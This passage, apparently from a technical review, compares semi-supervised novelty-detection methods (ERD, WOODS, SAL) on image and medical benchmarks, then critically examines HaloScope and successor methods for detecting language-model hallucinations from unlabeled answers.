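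*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) treats near novelties as the main problem and proposes a different method, Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement (ERD). Its example is a hospital that diagnoses X-rays automatically and wants to notice new diseases. At the end of each week, the hospital has an unlabeled batch of X-rays, which may include several patients with the same new condition.

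1. Start from the classifier already trained on the labeled data.
2. Pick one known class, say "cat", and give every wild input that label, whatever it shows.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on the labeled data and the relabeled wild data together. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out labeled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a different class each time. The main experiments use three copies.
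5. To score a new input, measure how much the copies disagree about it. For each pair, add up the absolute differences between their class probabilities and halve the sum, then average over the pairs.
6. Reject inputs whose score is above a threshold.

Suppose one copy has learned to call the wild data "cat" and another "ship". For an unknown animal, the first gives "cat" 0.8 and "ship" 0.1, and the second gives the reverse, so their disagreement is 0.7. For a truck, which is one of the labeled classes, both give "truck" 0.92 and differ only in how they divide the rest. If the first gives "cat" 0.06 and "ship" 0.02 and the second gives the reverse, their disagreement is 0.04.

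ERD is closely related to LoD, but it gives the wild data an existing label instead of a new one. Unlike WOODS as published, ERD needs no clean outliers for tuning, because it uses accuracy on familiar data to choose the stopping point and the other settings.

### Why training has to stop early

Nearly every familiar wild input is wrongly labeled "cat", but the labeled data contain many more images of the same classes with correct labels. The main experiments use 40,000 labeled images and 5,000 familiar wild ones, so about one in nine trucks in the training data is labeled "cat". The best possible classifier would therefore give "cat" a probability of 11% on a truck and 100% on a novelty that resembles nothing familiar. Two such classifiers, trained with different labels for the wild data, would disagree by 0.11 on trucks and by 1 on these novelties.

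With further training, real networks memorize the wrong labels. They start to label new trucks "cat" as well, so the copies disagree on familiar images as well as novel ones, and the false alarm rate rises. Accuracy on held-out familiar images drops at the same time, so the drop works as a signal to stop training. When Țifrea and colleagues used house-number digits 0 to 4 as known and 5 to 9 as unknown, this happened after seven epochs, well after the networks had fitted the wrong label to the unknown digits.

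With near novelties, the gap between those two moments closes. An unknown animal looks so much like the labeled ones that the network at first keeps giving it an animal label. On a split of CIFAR-10 into five known and five unknown classes, validation accuracy starts to fall around the eighth epoch, before the copies have fitted the wrong label to all the unknown images. Stopping there leaves some novelties undetected because the copies still agree on them, but training longer would cause false alarms.

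Țifrea and colleagues prove that a good stopping point exists for a two-layer network on data that form tight clusters. The number of training steps needed to reach it grows as the cluster centers become harder to tell apart, which fits the experiments. But the proof holds only if at most 6.3% of the labels in each cluster are wrong with five known classes, 2.8% with ten and 0.5% with fifty. The experiments worked with about 11% wrong labels in most clusters, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

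### ERD on photographs

Half of the wild pool is unknown in these tests, which is much more favorable than the 0.1 in SAL's tests. The table gives AUROC in percent. The ordinary ensemble is five classifiers trained without wild data, and nnPU is the positive-unlabeled method from the section on estimating π, here given the true share. The fourth method is a network trained to separate labeled from wild images, again with early stopping. The last column gives the share of familiar images that ERD rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones. This is the 2018 version of FPR95, so it can't be compared with SAL's figures.

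| Known and unknown | Ordinary ensemble | OE | nnPU | Labeled against wild | ERD | ERD, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 84 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| House numbers, 0–4 and 5–9 | 92 | 85 | 96 | 81 | 95 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes and five | 80 | 82 | 61 | 85 | 89 | 43 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes and 50 | 78 | 74 | 53 | 66 | 81 | 59 |

When the novelties are house numbers mixed with CIFAR-100 images, every method that uses the mixture detects them perfectly. When CIFAR-100 itself is split into fifty known and fifty unknown classes, separating labeled from wild data, the direct application of the 2010 ranking argument, does worse than an ensemble that never saw the wild data, and nnPU is barely better than guessing. The wild data in this split include 2,500 unknown images, about 50 per unknown class, which is very little for learning how these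 classes differ from fifty similar ones.

ERD probably does better because it also uses the class labels of the familiar data, which the other two methods don't use. Still, its lead over the ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-100 is only three points, and catching 95% of the unknown images would mean rejecting 59% of the familiar ones.

ERD's results depend heavily on how the copies' predictions are combined. The usual way to score an ensemble is to average the predictions and take the entropy, or spread, of the average. With this score, a five-copy ERD gets 63% on the split of CIFAR-100 instead of 81%. This is probably because five copies that each confidently name a different class for a novel image give an average spread over only five classes. A hard familiar image can leave all the copies unsure among dozens of classes, so it gets a higher novelty score.

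On the same two halves of CIFAR-100, SAL reaches an AUROC of 93.13%, far above ERD's, even though presumably only a tenth of SAL's pool came from unknown classes. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and Du and colleagues don't describe the pool for this test in detail. A version of ERD that trains each copy from scratch reaches 85% on this test and 95% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where it is level with SAL.

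Better features can help more than wild data. Țifrea and colleagues also tested an image transformer that was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large labeled collection, and fine-tuned without wild data. It reached 97% on the split of CIFAR-10 and 90% on the split of CIFAR-100, where a five-copy ERD reached 93% and 82%. But ImageNet-21k includes the CIFAR classes, so the "unknown" classes weren't new to the transformer. On the split of house-number digits, it got 89%, below ERD's 95%.

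### ERD on medical images

New diseases usually resemble the known classes. Țifrea and colleagues tested ERD on an existing benchmark of X-rays and retinal photographs. The only labels are "healthy" and "unhealthy", so the ensemble has two models. They report an average AUROC of 91% for ERD, compared with 85% for the best earlier method.

That average covers nine tests, and in six of them the unknown images come from another domain or were taken incorrectly, such as a frontal X-ray among lateral ones. ERD scores 97% or more on these six, and so do several older methods. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang list the three tests with new diseases separately in *Novel disease detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*. The table gives AUROC in percent. The second column shows the best score from four earlier detectors on each test, and the last shows the version of ERD with longer training,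 which averages 91% overall.

| Known images | Best earlier detector | ERD | ERD, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral chest X-rays | 55 | 77 | 72 |
| Frontal chest X-rays | 52 | 46 | 50 |
| Retinal photographs | 70 | 91 | 100 |

On frontal chest X-rays, every method, including ERD, does about as well as guessing, even though half of the pool showed new diseases. The gain on lateral X-rays is real, but the detector is still weak. Only the retinal result looks good, and there ERD may have learned to recognize the collection the images came from, for example by its cameras, instead of the disease. The retinal images with the new disease came from a different collection than the known ones, while the new-disease X-rays came from the same collections as the known ones.

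ERD can do that. Țifrea and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10v2, a second set of photographs of the same ten classes that other researchers had gathered to match the first. The version trained from scratch told the two sets apart with an AUROC of 91%, and it separated CIFAR-10 images from mildly corrupted copies with an average AUROC of 99%. They counted both results as successes because those tests were meant to find any change. But a hospital that replaced its X-ray machine would get a week of alarms about known diseases. This blurred-photograph problem is worse for near novelties, because the difference between two machines can easily be larger than the difference between two diseases.

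### WOODS on plant diseases

An independent researcher with no stake in WOODS wrote *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, the plant-disease evaluation. The labeled training set has 8,527 photographs of apple leaves in five known classes, four diseases and "healthy". The wild pool combines 1,505 held-out leaf photographs with 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, so π is about 0.52. ImageNet-O is a collection of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence.

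This is an unmatched test because the test outliers (cars, textures and flowers) don't come from the collection in the pool. Every method starts from a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 in percent, and its last column gives accuracy averaged over the five classes. The methods marked "clean" use the same 1,600 ImageNet-O images as WOODS, but with the images labeled as outliers.

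| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, ID only | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 93.4 |
| Energy score, ID only | 99.5 | 95.6 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 93.4 |
| Separate yes/no output per class, ID only | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 94.2 |
| WOODS | 85.8 | 59.7 | 84.7 | 76.7 | 91.6 |
| OE, clean | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 | 55.8 | 93.6 |
| Energy version of OE, clean | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 92.3 |
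| Extra "unknown" class, clean | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 94.4 |

WOODS beats the two standard scores that use only ID data, as it did on the unmatched CIFAR-100 tests. But it only ties with a much simpler method that uses no outliers and replaces the softmax with a separate yes/no output for each class. WOODS does 10 points worse than that method on flowers. All three methods that use clean outliers do better than WOODS on average.

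The 52-point gap to the energy version of OE is much larger than in the original experiments. There, on CIFAR-100, WOODS at π = 0.5 came within 2 points of that method with a clean pool. The cause may be the small pool, the tuning or the implementation.

WOODS was hard to train in this evaluation. With a multiplier step size of 0.1 and a false alarm limit of 0.05, both within the original settings, the penalty weight on false alarms grew past 20, validation accuracy fell by 20% and the energy of familiar images rose from −8 toward 0. Lowering the step size to 0.001, raising the limit to 0.1 and capping the penalty weight at 5 fixed this. The cap isn't part of WOODS, so the results in the table are for a modified version.

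The reported explanation is that the wild term came to dominate the loss, which is odd because a growing penalty on false alarms should push the energies of familiar images down. One possible cause is the sign of the slope in the published equation. With a slope of −1, a familiar image at an energy of −8 has a false alarm loss of 0.0003, far below the limit, so the penalty should not grow. With a slope of +1, the loss is 0.9997 and the penalty pushes the energy up. The reported collapse looks like the second case, but the sign used in the evaluation is not reported.

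### Are flowers close to diseased leaves?

The evaluation treats flowers as its near-OOD test, but its results give little support for that choice. Cars were about as hard as flowers for most methods, and the classifier with an extra "unknown" class missed 0.1% of the flowers without having trained on any images from the flower collection. A classifier that had only learned to recognize apple leaves would reject nearly all of these test images.

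A near novelty here would be an apple disease that the classifier had never seen. The original dataset contains some, among the rarer classes and the leaves with several diseases that the researcher dropped to simplify the task. Holding out one of those classes would have given a test much closer to what an orchard needs. The evaluation provides evidence about WOODS on a small, realistic dataset with unfamiliar outliers, but almost none about near novelties.

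The ranking has other limits. The researcher had a single laptop-class GPU and ran only small searches over settings, which hurts WOODS, the method with the most settings. The evaluation doesn't include SAL or report repeated runs. It also gives two AUROC values for softmax confidence on flowers, 41.5% in the results table and 58% in a later analysis. These add up to almost 100%, which suggests that one of them comes from a reversed score.

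### Have other groups reproduced WOODS and SAL?

Independent tests partly confirm the reported advantages of SAL and WOODS on near novelties. The strongest check comes from *LoD*, which re-ran both methods from published code on class-split tests. SAL beat WOODS on all four tests, so its advantage holds up outside the group that developed it. WOODS's advantage over OE did not hold up on average, though the researchers had little reason to tune SAL or WOODS carefully.

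The headline results on the shared benchmark have less support. *LoD* copied SAL's figures there, and *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, the thesis by SAL's first author, repeats the near-OOD figures. Du and colleagues ran WOODS on the near-OOD tests, but SAL and WOODS share an author. In the AUTO experiments, Yang and colleagues got much worse results from WOODS than its developers had, but they used a different network and a stream of inputs. SAL's average of 1.88% on CIFAR-100, which later papers quote as the figure to beat, still comes from its developers' own runs.

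## HaloScope: unlabeled language model answers as a mixture

Nobody checks most of the answers a deployed language model gives, so they form an unlabeled pool. Some are hallucinations, statements that sound plausible but are false or unsupported. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) trains a detector for false answers on this pool. Like SAL, it uses a filter followed by a classifier and models the pool as a Huber mixture. Each item is a question together with the model's answer, and π is the share of answers that are hallucinated.

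### The algorithm

1. Run each question and answer through the language model and record its internal representation of the last token (a word or part of one) at one chosen layer. This gives a vector $f_i$ with thousands of entries.
2. Subtract the average vector of the whole pool from each $f_i$.
3. Find the $k$ perpendicular directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ along which the vectors vary most. These are the top singular vectors, and the singular values $\sigma_j$ measure how much variation each one captures.
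4. Score each answer by its squared projections onto these directions, weighted by the singular values:

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,\langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2$$

5. Treat answers that score above a threshold $T$ as candidate hallucinations and all the others as candidate truthful answers.
6. Train a small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to separate the two sets, using the sigmoid loss. Its output is the truthfulness score for new answers.

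As with SAL, filtering mistakes weaken the training signal without changing which classifier is best, as long as the misplaced answers are typical of their kind. But in HaloScope, both sets can contain mistakes. If a share $a$ of the candidate truthful answers and a share $b$ of the candidate hallucinations are really truthful, the useful part of the loss has weight $a-b$, or 0.4 when $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.4. If $b$ exceeds $a$, the weight is negative and training produces a detector that rates false answers as more truthful than true ones.

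### What changes from SAL

HaloScope scores an answer by its representation instead of a gradient, so its filter needs neither a loss nor a predicted label. More importantly, it has no clean sample like SAL's labeled images, only the mixture and a small validation set. The 2010 theorem requires a sample of familiar data as well as a mixture, so it does not cover HaloScope. Du and colleagues describe the work on unlabeled data in OOD detection as a different problem from theirs.

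A clean sample of true statements would be easy to collect from human writing, but a detector trained on it could learn to tell human text from model text. There is a hint of this in the results for one baseline, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a classifier to give a statement and its negation opposite truth values. On LLaMA-2-7B, CCS did better on all four datasets when trained on the model's own answers instead of human-written ones.

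HaloScope uses a labeled validation set of 100 question–answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. On the smallest dataset, the unlabeled pool has 512 answers, so there is about one labeled answer for every five unlabeled ones. Du and colleagues write that the method needs no manual annotation, and in their experiments the labels come from an automatic comparison with reference answers. A deployer without reference answers would have to check the 100 answers by hand.

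### Results

The experiments use four question-answering datasets. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and TriviaQA has 9,960 trivia questions. In CoQA (7,983 questions) and TyDiQA-GP (3,696), the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. The experiments reserve a quarter of each dataset for testing. The models are LLaMA-2-chat and OPT, each in two sizes with about 7 and 13 billion weights.

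An answer counts as truthful if it scores above 0.5 against a reference answer on BLEURT, a learned measure of how close two texts are in meaning. The baselines are measures of the model's uncertainty about its wording, measures of agreement among ten sampled answers, prompts that ask the model for its confidence, and CCS. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the best baseline on each dataset.

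| Model and method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, best baseline | 67.95 | 75.96 | 74.70 | 80.38 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, HaloScope | 78.64 | 77.40 | 76.42 | 94.04 |
| OPT-6.7B, best baseline | 63.91 | 71.49 | 71.23 | 75.28 |
| OPT-6.7B, HaloScope | 73.17 | 72.36 | 77.64 | 80.98 |

HaloScope ranks first in every comparison, but its lead on TriviaQA is under 2 points with both models. It also needs less computation at test time than the methods that sample ten answers to each question. All of these detectors are much weaker than the image detectors of earlier sections. If the scores of true and false answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 78.64% would mean a miss rate of about 70% at a 5% false alarm rate.

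As with SAL, performance depends on the filter. Picking the candidates by semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across sampled answers, lowers AUROC on TruthfulQA from 78.64% to 65.98%, and picking them by CCS score lowers it to 69.13%. Detection is best with layers in the middle of the network, and adding up the scores from all layers gives an AUROC of only 65.82%.

The choice of correctness metric affects the baselines more than it affects HaloScope. Under ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping words, HaloScope drops to 74.16% on TruthfulQA and still leads. Lexical similarity, which measures agreement between sampled answers, rises from 55.69% to 67.78%, and perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model that generated it, falls from 56.77% to 42.62%. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that many detectors that look good under ROUGE do much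 worse when a language model judges correctness. For Mistral, AUROCs under the two kinds of label had a correlation of only 0.55. *DRIFT* (2026) rejects string matching as unreliable and uses GPT-4o to judge answers instead. BLEURT is less crude than string matching, but a fixed similarity threshold can still mark a correct answer as false because of its wording.

Detectors may also score high because wrong answers read differently from right ones, for example by being longer. *PARALLAX* (2026) checks for this by comparing detectors with a text-only baseline, and treats a lead of less than 5 points as a possible artifact. The HaloScope experiments include no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 94.04% on TyDiQA-GP comes from the language model's internal state.

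### The gap to true labels, and transfer

When Du and colleagues trained the classifier on true labels for the same 512 answers, AUROC on TruthfulQA rose only from 78.64% to 81.04%. They conclude that HaloScope nearly matches full supervision. But the test set has only about 200 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, and 78.64% looks high by chance. AUROC was 73.00% with 400 unlabeled answers and 75.50% with 500, and 12 more answers can hardly explain a further gain of 3 points. A different random split gave 76.39%. The supervised classifier is also a low benchmark, since it learned from only 512 examples.

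In the transfer test, Du and colleagues took directions from one dataset and used them on another. With directions from TriviaQA, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 76.26%. The classifier still trained on unlabeled answers from the target dataset, so this is an easier test than moving a finished detector to new questions. They list a drastic shift between the unlabeled data and the test data as a limitation.

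### Are false answers outliers?

An image of an unknown class is unfamiliar by definition, but a false answer may be familiar. For example, TruthfulQA includes a question about what happens if you eat after 8pm. The popular misconception presumably appears many times in a model's training data, so the false answer may be the more typical one. Conversely, a model can give a true answer about an obscure subject if the prompt contains the right passage. The claim that hallucinations lie farther from the center of the pool therefore needs empirical support. The paper's plot of the scores shows a reasonable separation, but only for TyDiQA-GP, the dataset on which HaloScope does best.

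The second difference is the share of false answers, π. Du and colleagues assume that most answers are truthful, but they do not report π for their datasets, and they do not vary it as the SAL experiments do. In some uses, most answers are false. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) measured hallucination rates of 44.1% to 76.5% for five models that answer questions about medical images, with four of the five above half.

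Suppose true and false answers differ only in their average representations, which are a distance $D$ apart, and the leading direction $v_1$ points from the true average to the false one. After HaloScope subtracts the pool's average, the true answers are centered at $-\pi D$ along this direction and the false ones at $(1-\pi)D$. The squares of these positions determine the score, and the table gives them for $D=1$.

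| Share of false answers (π) | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.765 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

At π = 0.1, the score separates false answers well from true ones. At π = 0.5, it no longer separates them, and above that it selects true answers as candidate hallucinations, so the classifier learns to flag true answers instead of false ones. SAL avoids this by subtracting the average of labeled data, which keeps the familiar inputs near zero at any π.

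A small π also makes the leading direction less likely to separate the two groups. The difference between the groups adds $\pi(1-\pi)D^2$ to the variance along the line between them, which is $0.09D^2$ at π = 0.1 and $0.25D^2$ at π = 0.5. That line becomes the leading direction only if its variance exceeds the variance from other differences among the answers, such as their topic or length. This is most likely when the two groups are equally large, but the squared score is useless in that case.

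If false answers are more scattered than true ones in real representations, they can score higher even when they are the majority. The 100 validation labels can also help the method choose a layer where the filter works. But the published method always treats high-scoring answers as hallucinations, so the labels cannot reverse this rule.

### Successors and later tests

In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model's ordinary representations do not separate true answers from false ones well, because the model is trained to produce fluent text. Their method learns a single vector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), and adds it to the representations at a middle layer when the model processes a finished answer.

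1. Label a few answers, 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for the other datasets.
2. Train the vector so that the final representations of the true answers cluster around one center and those of the false answers around another.
3. Assign labels to the unlabeled answers by their closeness to the two centers, while forcing the shares of true and false labels to match those in the labeled examples.
4. Add the 128 most confident of these answers to the labeled set and train again.

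Step 3 gives the method a rough estimate of π, which HaloScope lacks. With 32 labels and π = 0.5, the estimate's standard error is about 0.09. The labels also show which cluster corresponds to false answers, so the detector does not reverse when most answers are false.

The table gives AUROC in percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B. SciQ contains science questions, and NQ Open contains questions that people typed into Google. SAPLMA is an earlier classifier trained on fully labeled answers.

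| Method | Labels for training | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | None | 70.6 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 62.7 |
| TSV, labeled examples only | 32 or 64 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 71.2 |
| TSV with unlabeled answers | 32 or 64 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.1 |
| SAPLMA | All | 78.2 | 83.7 | 77.3 | 62.8 |
| TSV with all labels | All | 85.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

The unlabeled answers add 3 to 5 points to TSV, and the rest of its lead over HaloScope comes from the vector and the few labels. Both methods also tune on the same 100 labeled pairs, so a developer who has those pairs for HaloScope already has three times as many labels as TSV needs for training on TruthfulQA. TSV also passed a harder transfer test, in which a vector trained on TruthfulQA reached 79.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 84.0% for one trained on TriviaQA itself.

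HaloScope did much worse in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets that also cover summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. HaloScope's average AUROC was 58.5% on Qwen3-8B and 57.9% on Qwen3-14B, compared with 64.8% and 68.6% for perplexity, which needs no training, and 75.7% and 73.3% for SAPLMA.

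This is weak evidence about the original method, because Li and colleagues reimplemented it with several changes. Their version uses the last layer by default, although middle layers worked best in the original experiments. It averages the representations of the answer's tokens instead of taking the last one, and it replaces the small network with logistic regression. It also chooses the number of directions, the threshold and whether high or low scores indicate a hallucination using the labels of the whole training set, which should have helped. The results for the two Llama models are even less reliable, because 9 of HaloScope's 17 figures are identical for both models to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

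Du and Li co-wrote both TSV and OpenHalDet, so neither comparison is independent. The two papers' results for the same model family differ sharply. On TriviaQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, HaloScope's AUROC is 76.2% in the TSV paper and 56.3% in OpenHalDet, though the OpenHalDet figure is one of the duplicated ones.

### From detection to abstention

Du and colleagues suggest that a chat service could check each answer before showing it to the user, but they do not test this. TSV only classifies finished answers, and Park and colleagues do not use it to withhold answers in their main experiments. Li and colleagues exclude "I don't know" answers.

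AUROC alone gives a rough estimate of how many true answers a service would withhold along with the false ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are false and a detector matches HaloScope's AUROC of 78.64% on TruthfulQA, catching 80% of the false answers would mean withholding 240 false answers and about 270 true ones, again assuming bell curves of equal width. Users would then see about 490 answers, of which 60, or 12%, would be false, compared with 30% without the detector.
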